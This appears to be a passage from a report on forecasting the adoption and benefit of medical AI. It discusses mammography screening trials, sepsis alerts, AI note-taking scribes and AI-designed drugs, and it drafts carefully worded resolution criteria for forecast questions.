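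The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A forecast question would resolve Yes on this result if it relied on news reports, but No if it required the confidence interval to exclude 1. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55.

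Sensitivity did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity can therefore rise even if every extra cancer is harmless. If AI is finding dangerous cancers early, the researchers should find fewer cancers in the AI group at later screening rounds.

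### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and either could use AI. The software labelled some mammograms as normal, and it alerted radiologists if they cleared one it had classified as highly suspicious. The cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls did not increase.

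The radiologists chose when to use the AI, which biased the comparison. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, so the group without AI contained more women with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. Afterwards they were 6.7 and 5.7. Much of the reported benefit therefore depends on the correction.

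The type of cancer also matters. In situ cancers are still confined to where they began, and some never spread. Invasive cancers have already grown into the surrounding tissue.

| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | US, with / without CAD | MASAI, with / without AI | Germany, with / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1 / 4.1 | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 |
| Invasive | 2.9 / 3.0 | 5.1 / 4.1 | 5.2 / 4.8 |
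| In situ | 1.2 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 0.9 | 1.4 / 0.8 |

The US and German figures come from statistical models, so in situ and invasive cancers don't always add up to the total. In all three studies, radiologists with software found more in situ cancers. Only MASAI found a clear rise in invasive cancers, since the increase in the German study could be due to chance. A question about in situ cancers would have resolved Yes even for CAD.

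### Paying for use and waiting for proof

In the United States, each clinic could decide whether to buy CAD. Once Medicare paid more for mammograms read with it, a clinic could earn back the cost without showing that its patients benefited. CAD was costing more than $400 million a year by the time Lehman and colleagues published their results. US clinics can still buy software that has never been tested in a randomised trial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 258 AI medical devices that the FDA authorised in 2025, and reports that only 2.4% of devices with clinical studies had randomised data.

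A national screening programme, by contrast, pays for the readers itself, so it gains from AI mainly by needing fewer of them. The NHS programme carries out about 2.1 million screens a year (Department of Health and Social Care, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, 2025). With two readings per screen, a cut like MASAI's would eliminate nearly 1.9 million readings a year. But a mistake would affect the whole country, so the NHS has good reason to ask for evidence first. The University of Cambridge, which is running the British trial with the University of Warwick, says the NHS will change its screening only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026).

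The trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), will enrol about 660,000 women at around 30 centres. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In one, two people read each mammogram as usual. In another, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI reads the mammogram first, and its score determines whether one or two people read it next. The researchers will randomise clinic days instead of individual women, and each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random.

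The EDITH trial started late. In early 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start that April. The registry later gave a start date of May 2026, and recruitment began in November 2026. A forecaster who treated the first date as certain would have been wrong by 19 months about when the trial would start, before even estimating when it would change screening.

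ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they are short of radiologists, and that Norway and Australia are running randomised trials. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started using it. A staff shortage can thus speed up adoption, much as a fee did in the United States. It may not do so in Britain, which is also short of radiologists. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

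### Detection, interval cancers or deaths

The choice of outcome affects when a question about benefit can resolve. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives the EDITH trial's duration as three years. If recruitment takes that long, the last women will have their mammograms in late 2029.

| Measure of benefit | Follow-up after the last mammogram | Earliest EDITH result |
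|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | A few months | 2030 |
| Interval cancers | Three years | About 2033 |
| Deaths from breast cancer | At least ten years | About 2040, if anyone counts them |

The question "Will EDITH report fewer interval cancers by the end of 2030?" would almost certainly resolve No, however good the software is, because the follow-up won't be complete. Even the 2033 result may be inconclusive. British women wait three years between screens instead of about two. Even if that doubled the number of interval cancers per woman, confirming a 12% reduction would take nearly 300,000 women in each group, and EDITH's groups will have about 220,000. A pooled analysis of several countries' trials would be more likely to detect a real reduction, and a question that accepted one might resolve sooner.

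Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are even harder to use. British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, or 0.62 per 1,000 screens. If AI increased that by a quarter, one round of screening would prevent about 34 more deaths in an EDITH group. If 800 women in each group died of breast cancer during the follow-up, chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 40. The result would also be about obsolete software, since the German study's AI product went through ten updates in under two years.

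Sensitivity needs a stated follow-up period too. Radiologists working without software had a sensitivity of 87% in the US study and 74% in MASAI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms, reported a sensitivity of 44% for the first human reader. These figures can't be compared directly because the follow-up lasted one year in the US study, two in MASAI and 39 months in the NHS evaluation. A longer follow-up includes more cancers that were too small to see on the original mammogram or had not yet developed.

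### A pair of questions for 2030

For a 2030 deadline, then, the benefit question has to rely on detection. Limiting it to invasive cancers makes a misleading Yes less likely.

> **Use.** Will AI help read at least half of the mammograms in England's NHS breast screening programme in 2030? The total is all routine screening mammograms taken that year. AI helps read a mammogram if it replaces a human reader, determines how many people read the images, or shows a reader its assessment before the final decision on recall. Mammograms in a research trial or a pilot less than 24 months old count towards the total but not as AI use. The organiser settles the question using figures that NHS England publishes by 31 December 2031. If there are none, the organiser asks every screening service for its count and uses the replies if they cover at least 80% of the mammograms. If they don't reach 80% by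 30 June 2032, the question is void.

> **Benefit.** Will EDITH find that AI helps detect more invasive cancers? The answer is Yes if, in at least one of the two AI groups, readers found more invasive cancers per 1,000 women than in the group with two human readers, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. That AI group must also stay within the trial's own limit of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. Only women screened by 31 December 2030 count. The first full comparison that the researchers publish by 31 December 2031 settles the question. If they stop the trial early because AI does harm or brings no benefit, the answer is No. If they have published no comparison by the deadline for any other reason, the question is void.

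A three-person panel, like the one for the eye screening question, settles disputes. Under the rule about stopping early, forecasters who were too optimistic still receive a penalty if AI does badly.

A reasonable forecast is about 2% for use and, if the benefit question isn't void, about 55% for benefit. If EDITH reports in 2030, the NHS will have at most a few months to decide, buy the software and install it across the country. MASAI makes a gain in detection likely, but the weaker German result for invasive cancers and the limit on recalls lower the chance of a Yes. The most likely outcome by 2030 is therefore evidence of better detection but no routine use, the reverse of what happened with CAD. Forecasters have little to disagree about at 2%, so an organiser could also ask the use question for 2034, or for Sweden, where AI use is already spreading.

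In England, a Yes on use would be good evidence of benefit, because the NHS has said it will adopt AI only if the evidence supports it. In the United States, a Yes on use of CAD was weak evidence of benefit, because Medicare paid for CAD whether or not it was beneficial.

### Whether CAD is a fair comparison

A developer of deep-learning software could object that CAD's failure is irrelevant to newer products, and the technical difference is large. In the German study, the AI showed radiologists alerts for 2,233 women, 204 of whom had cancers that the radiologists had been about to miss. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas CAD would have produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer, even on the optimistic estimate. MASAI also provides randomised evidence from ordinary screening, which counts for more in a forecast of detection than the record of an older product.

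CAD's history is still a reason to expect somewhat smaller gains in routine use than in trials. Early studies suggested that CAD could improve detection by up to 20%. Wu and colleagues report that researchers blame the later disappointment on changes in how doctors used the software and on the switch from film to digital mammograms. Newer systems could run into similar problems. When researchers tried Google's system at 12 NHS sites, they found it needed a new threshold for what counted as suspicious, because the mammograms differed from those in the earlier evaluation.

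The German data may also show the problem that Lehman and colleagues suspected with CAD. Among mammograms that the AI labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women when at least one of them used the AI, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did. The label may have made the radiologists who saw it less careful. But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists could have produced the same pattern by moving harder cases to their usual software.

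How a service is paid for and organised matters more for forecasts of use than the type of algorithm. A fee alone isn't enough, as the slow start of AI for diabetic eye screening shows. CAD was easier to adopt because radiologists were already reading mammograms and only had to add software, while family doctors had to start photographing eyes. A new US fee for deep-learning software in mammography would be much more like the CAD case than the eye screening one. Forecasters would need a way to measure the fee's effect, though, because the existing billing code for CAD doesn't distinguish the new software from the old.

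## Sepsis alerts and AI note-taking: tools that spread through record systems

Sepsis alerts and AI note-taking required much less of their users than AI eye screening did. Both work inside or attached to the electronic health record, which US hospital staff already have open all day. Each reached hundreds of hospitals within a few years, before there was much independent evidence that it worked.

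### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. When a score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. A lower threshold catches more cases of sepsis but produces more false alarms.

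Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time University of Michigan researchers published an independent test in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance), much worse than Epic had reported. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

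Epic disputed the result, partly over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but defines sepsis by billing codes, which the team considers too imprecise. A forecast question about the model's accuracy could have resolved either way, depending on which definition it used. The accuracy also varies by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests.

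The first version also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this and other faults, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. When the new version correctly flagged sepsis, its score typically passed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors placed any order suggesting they suspected sepsis.

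False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, which means three to seven false alarms for each correct one. The 60% excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

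Hospitals were slow to drop the old version of Epic's sepsis alert despite its poor results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 731 hospitals, about 12% of all US hospitals, were using the new version.

The evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes mostly from systems other than Epic's. Stanford HAI reports an 18.7% relative fall in sepsis deaths with TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed, and a 17% fall (1.9 percentage points) with COMPOSER at UC San Diego. It presents both as 2025 results, but the papers it links to date from 2022 and 2024. Neither study randomised patients. The COMPOSER study compared deaths before and after the system went live. The TREWS study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in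 that time, and these groups may have differed in other ways. Wong and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of Epic's model on deaths. A forecaster in 2018 would have needed to give very different probabilities for use and for benefit, as with computer-aided detection on mammograms.

### How AI note-taking spread

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record a visit, usually on the doctor's phone, and draft a clinical note for the doctor to edit and sign. One of the first large deployments began in October 2023, when the Permanente Medical Group in California offered a scribe to its doctors. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a report that this kind of rollout reached over 3,000 clinicians at one organisation. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026)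 reports that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic's record system had adopted a scribe by June 2025, though that figure may include hospitals that were still installing one.

Hospitals bought AI scribes from their own budgets, without waiting for Medicare to create a fee. They hoped to earn the money back through less burnout, more visits and fuller billing. Northwestern Medicine reported that doctors who used an AI scribe in more than half of visits saw 11.3 more patients a month. Savings on staff can also pay for the software. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe at the University of Wisconsin's health system fell from 250 to 35 as AI spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million. This is a clearer effect on the workforce than any in radiology since 2016, though it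 affected scribes rather than doctors.

### What the randomised trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be due to chance.

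Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If all the time Nabla saved came from the visits in which doctors used it, it cut note time in those visits by about a third. But doctors used DAX slightly more often and it saved almost no time, so low use can't be the only reason the average savings were small.

The Wisconsin trial gave a scribe made by Abridge to 66 clinicians who were willing to use it, in three randomly ordered waves, with those still waiting as the comparison group. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that after 24 weeks, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and clinicians spent 0.36 hours (22 minutes) less a day on documentation. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, with a *p*-value of 0.04. The researchers had two main outcomes and required *p* below 0.025 for each, so they did not count this as an effect. An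 apparent fall in after-hours work was no longer significant when they removed extreme values.

| Study | Design | Time saved | Burnout or exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, DAX | Randomised, 2 months | 1.7% of note time (not significant) | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale |
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised, 2 months | 9.5% of note time | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (not significant) |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | Randomised waves, 24 weeks | 22 minutes a day | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale |

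Larger studies without randomisation found savings of a similar size. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who didn't. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour day. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most of the clinicians thought they were saving several hours. A question about time saved should therefore specify computer logs as its source.

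Published summaries can exaggerate the savings further. Stanford HAI's highlights mention doctors "spending up to 83% less time writing notes", but the only 83% figure in the chapter itself is Sharp HealthCare's reported reduction in note-writing effort, not time.

Burnout seems to improve more than saving 16 minutes a day would explain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no control group. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the study of 1,809 adopters, told Mass General Brigham that the time savings probably don't account for all of the change. Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial described less mental strain and more attention to the patient, which is a plausible explanation. Another is that volunteers report feeling better because they like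 the tool and know that their answers may decide whether they keep it. The randomised trials don't rule this out, because doctors know whether they have a scribe. Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found that exhaustion fell by 0.35 points, but they rate the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low.

The evidence on note quality conflicts. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). But the humans worked from recordings rather than writing notes between patients during a clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe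 technology* compared notes from real appointments, though only 18 pairs, and found that AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6.

Neither comparison tests AI drafts that a doctor has corrected, which are what usually go into the record. The doctor's checking is therefore important, and doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

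### Chatbots and medical search

A doctor can start using a chatbot on a phone during a shift, without a contract, committee approval or an installation. The same is true of OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers medical questions with references. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, calls it a dominant product and says that doctors often bypass their IT departments to use AI. According to Stanford HAI, OpenEvidence reports that 40% of US physicians have adopted it. Adoption could mean anything from daily use to having once opened an account, and only the company has the logs that would show which.

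In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Those figures cover every kind of AI, so they don't measure how many doctors consult a chatbot about patients. Hospital surveys are even less useful for this, because an administrator may not know what doctors do on their own phones.

A hospital that runs its own chatbot can measure how often staff use it. Stanford's ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record, had 23,000 sessions among 1,075 trained users in its first three months of wide release. That is about 1.6 sessions per user per week, so all 1,075 could accurately be counted as users in a survey even though they did most of their work without it.

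### Why many of these tools need no authorisation

Whether US medical device rules cover software depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administration and record-keeping. It also excludes some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the reasons for the advice instead of relying on it. AI scribes generally fall outside the rules because they draft a document, while the doctor handles diagnosis and treatment. The case for excluding a scribe would be weaker if it began recommending treatments. Makers of general chatbots don't market them for diagnosing patients, and the maker of a search tool that shows its references can argue that doctors can check its answers.

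Sepsis alerts fit these exclusions less well, because a nurse can't easily check how a model arrived at a score of 37 and the alert calls for quick action. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised one such product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. By then hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's model for years without authorisation. Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) report in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* that a model a hospital builds and uses only in-house doesn't need authorisation in the United States or Europe. Handler reports that the FDA has since signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software.

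A forecasting question about authorisation will therefore miss most of these tools. Forecasters who counted FDA decisions would have had no warning that AI scribes were about to spread.

### How much faster they were

The table compares these tools with the two screening technologies from earlier cases. The 2020 starting date is the launch of the original DAX, which relied on people to check its drafts.

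| Tool | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | Release, 2018 | Hundreds of hospitals use it, by 2021 | About 3 years or less |
| AI note-taking | Original DAX, 2020 | 62.6% of hospitals with Epic, June 2025 | About 5 years |
| AI note-taking | Permanente rollout, October 2023 | 62.6% of hospitals with Epic, June 2025 | 1 year 8 months |
| AI note-taking | UCLA trial published, November 2025 | 62.6% of hospitals with Epic, June 2025 | −5 months |
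| Computer-aided detection | FDA approval, 1998 | 74% of Medicare mammograms, 2008 | About 10 years |
| AI eye screening | First papers, about 2000 | Half of the patients who are due | More than 23 years (censored at the end of 2023) |

The Permanente rollout is the most reasonable starting point for scribes, because it was the first sign that thousands of doctors would use one in ordinary practice. Measured from there, scribes took less than two years, while the authorised diagnostic tools took between one and more than two decades. This nearly tenfold difference is large enough to put the fast tools in a separate reference class.

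Part of the gap arises because the scribe figures count a hospital as an adopter once it has a scribe, whereas the mammography and eye screening figures count patients. A lag from "first credible demonstration" barely makes sense for the Epic model, since the first prominent independent test found that it worked poorly.

### What "used by hospitals" means

Surveys from around 2025 give very different figures for AI note-taking. All 43 health systems in a Duke-led survey reported "adoption activities", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Becker's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* puts adoption at 79% of organisations. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* puts it at 68% in 2026 after growth of 62% in a year, which implies about 42% in 2025. The surveys differ in their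 samples and in what they count as adoption, so a system that has only begun a pilot could be counted in the Duke-led survey but not in the 42%.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 doctors who see equal numbers of patients. It buys 400 licences for an AI scribe, and last month 250 doctors used it in 40% of their visits. The hospital then counts as using AI, 40% of its doctors have the scribe, 25% use it, and it drafts 10% of the notes. Use varies at least as much in real hospitals. In one emergency department, doctors used a scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of those visits. At Wisconsin, where 556 clinicians now have a scribe, it drafts 64.2% of the notes for which it is suitable. Of the 1,809 adopters in the larger study, only 577 were known to use a scribe for at least half of their notes.

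Surveys by the federal office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. ASTP left out hospitals that didn't answer or didn't know. A hospital counts toward the 71% if it uses even one model, such as one that predicts sepsis or missed appointments.

Some headline figures for AI adoption include hospitals that only plan to use it, while others count only enterprise-wide use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* adds the 31.5% of hospitals that were using generative AI in 2024 to the 24.7% that planned to start within a year. The total reaches half only if three-quarters of the hospitals with plans carry them out. HIT Consultant (2026) quotes a Deloitte survey in which 2% of health systems had deployed generative AI across the enterprise, though about 30% were running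 it at scale in some areas. A system where every clinic doctor has an AI scribe could still be excluded from the 2% because its wards and billing office have no generative AI.

The following question fixes the meaning as use in most visits, and a panel like the earlier ones settles disputes.

> Will AI draft the notes for at least half of outpatient visits at US hospitals in 2030? The total is all adult visits in 2030, in person or by video, to clinics owned by non-federal acute care hospitals, including visits to clinicians without access to note-drafting software. A note counts as AI-drafted if software produces a draft from a recording of the visit and the clinician signs a note that keeps some of that text. Visits in a research trial, or in a pilot less than 24 months old, stay in the total but do not count as AI use. The question resolves Yes if the share is 50.0% or higher in the first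 public analysis of record-system logs that applies these definitions to at least 5 million visits in at least 20 health systems. If no such analysis appears by 31 December 2031, the organiser will ask a random sample of 200 hospitals for the same count and use the combined total if at least 100 reply by 31 December 2032. Otherwise, the question is void.

The annual technology survey of the American Hospital Association (2026) would be an easier source, and it now asks regularly about AI. But knowing whether a hospital uses AI isn't enough to work out the share of visits, so the survey would need a new question.

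A reasonable forecast is about 55%. If 80% of clinicians have a scribe in 2030 and use it in 65% of visits, roughly Wisconsin's current rate, the share will be 52%. Better software and pressure to cut costs could push it higher, while small and rural hospitals may lag. The health systems most likely to publish their logs probably also use scribes the most, which adds a few points to the chance of a Yes even if overall use is no higher.

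## Drugs designed with AI: what counts and how long trials take

A company can't sell a new drug without a regulator's approval, so forecasters can score forecasts about AI-designed drugs against a dated public decision, which they can't do for AI note-taking. It is harder to decide which drugs count as AI-designed.

Public predictions rarely specify this. On 21 January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, said he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, was still preparing for the first human trials that July. The year ended without a trial, and Reuters'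 *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that Hassabis then moved the date to the end of 2026.

Hassabis's prediction was about Isomorphic's own drugs. If it had been about the whole field, it would already have been met five years earlier. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that the British company Exscientia helped design with AI, entered a trial in Japan in January 2020.

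Another forecast depends even more on which drugs count as AI-designed. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), from the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes Raminderpal Singh's February forecast that "the most consequential development of 2026 will be Phase III results". Phase III is the last and largest round of trials before approval. In June the Japanese company Takeda announced Phase III results for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that many news outlets called AI-designed. If zasocitinib doesn't count, the forecast depends on other candidates, and the best known of these had barely begun Phase III.

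### What makes a drug AI-designed

Drug developers usually start by choosing a target, often a protein involved in the disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. AI can help with either step, so which drugs count as designed with AI depends on how much help the definition requires.

| Definition | A drug that meets it | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chose the target and generated the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Phase III |
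| AI designed the molecule, whoever chose the target | GB-0895, for severe asthma | Phase III |
| Software of any kind did much of the design | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Under FDA review |
| AI found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | FDA approved this use in 2022 |

According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify the target of its drug rentosertib and to generate the molecule. The target is TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring, which rentosertib blocks. Generate:Biomedicines used generative AI to engineer the antibody GB-0895, but an approved asthma drug already acted on the same target.

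Zasocitinib's designers relied largely on physics simulations. According to IntuitionLabs, Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began work around 2016 with free energy perturbation, which simulates the forces between atoms to estimate how a small change to a molecule would alter the strength of its binding to a target. The method doesn't rely on patterns learned from data, so a definition that requires machine learning would exclude it. The drug's target, TYK2, was also already known.

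Which AI-designed drug entered Phase III first depends on the definition. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that a patient had taken the first dose in rentosertib's new trial, which it called the "World's First Phase III Trial of a Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug". But GB-0895's Phase III trial had started nine months earlier. A narrower claim by McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, is easier to defend because it counts only drugs for which AI identified the target, generated the molecule and guided the clinical development.

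Counts of the whole field vary for the same reason. Medspark, an industry tracker, counted more than 173 programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 75 AI-discovered drugs had entered trials, and that 67 of them were still in progress in 2023. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues), as reported in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), found 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials. The field grew about sevenfold in just over two years by Medspark's count, but by little more than half if 117 is compared with 75.

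By December 2026, the FDA had approved no drug that meets any of the first three definitions. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the date for a decision on zasocitinib. Baricitinib, an arthritis drug the FDA had approved, does meet the fourth definition, because the company BenevolentAI used AI in 2020 to propose it as a treatment for COVID-19. This looser definition matters because Jayatunga and colleagues also counted drugs that AI had matched to a new disease.

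### How question writers dealt with "AI-designed"

*Welcome to the Roche AI Forecasting Challenge* (Good Judgment, 2025) describes a four-month contest that the drug company Roche sponsored in 2025 on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. In one question, forecasters predicted how many of Insilico's drug candidates would have entered a "US FDA-registered Phase III clinical trial" by 30 September 2025 (Good Judgment Open, 2025). For a drug to count, Insilico's announcement had to "explicitly state the use of Insilico's AI platforms" in identifying it. This rule means the organiser doesn't have to judge how much the AI contributed, but it lets Insilico decide what counts through the wording of its announcements.

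The crowd had given zero a 95% probability, and the question resolved that way. Insilico's most advanced drug was only in Phase II when the question opened, so forecasters had little to disagree about.

A later deadline would have exposed two ambiguities in the question. First, it is unclear whether rentosertib's Phase III trial counts as "FDA-registered". The trial takes place only in China but appears in the US government's public registry, which the National Library of Medicine runs, and the explanatory text under the question omits the condition. Second, "entered" could refer to the announced start of the trial or to the first dose. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the start on 7 July, two months before the company announced the first dose, so a question with a deadline of 31 July 2026 could have resolved either way.

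Another question in the contest, also on Good Judgment Open (2025), asked which of four large drug companies would first announce that it was buying an "AI-centered" startup for at least $500 million. A startup counted if it was founded in 2019 or later and "characterizes itself as a firm that primarily uses AI technologies" to find drugs. The founding year is easy to check, but the 2019 cutoff excluded Insilico, which was founded in 2014. The question resolved as none of the four, an outcome to which the crowd had given a 90% probability.

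Roche asked on Good Judgment Open (2026) how many of Absci, Insilico, Isomorphic and Recursion would announce an initial regulatory filing for a new drug between 9 February and 29 May 2026. "Filing" here means an application to begin human trials, which comes years before any application to sell the drug. Because the question names companies, nobody has to decide whether a drug is AI-designed. However, a drug that Insilico's chemists designed by hand would count, while one that Generate:Biomedicines designed with AI would not.

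The crowd's early forecast gave a 35% chance to none of the four and a 50% chance to exactly one. The 35% looks too high, because in December 2025 Insilico reported 10 programmes with permission for human trials, and in April 2026 it reported 13. However, it may have filed for some of them before the question opened.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on whether a drug designed with a significant contribution from an "AlphaFold-like system" would pass Phase I by the end of 2025, and Mantic mirrored the question. AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The AI had to have played "a crucial role in the drug's design", which a paper, a patent filing or a statement from the developer could establish. This rule is closer to what people care about than Roche's company list, but applying it takes more judgement. The drug also had to have projected lifetime revenue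 of at least $1 billion, which excluded trivial cases but made the question's resolution depend on another forecast.

The market's creator resolved it Yes on 15 December 2025 because of GB-0895, a drug from Generate:Biomedicines. The company had announced good Phase I results and moved straight to Phase III. But the rules required the last day of the trial to fall in 2025, and one trader pointed out that the Phase I trial wouldn't formally end until May 2027. The creator consulted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose assessment was that the drug met every criterion except having passed Phase I. The creator decided that this was close enough.

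Read literally, the rules required a No. But a trader who lost money agreed with the Yes resolution, probably because a drug already in Phase III has, for a forecaster's purposes, passed Phase I. The creator could have avoided the problem by accepting either a completed trial or the start of a later phase. Commenters paid much less attention to whether the company's software was "AlphaFold-like". The creator was curious how much of the work the AI had done, but thought the company probably wouldn't disclose that in detail soon.

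### Rentosertib's results so far

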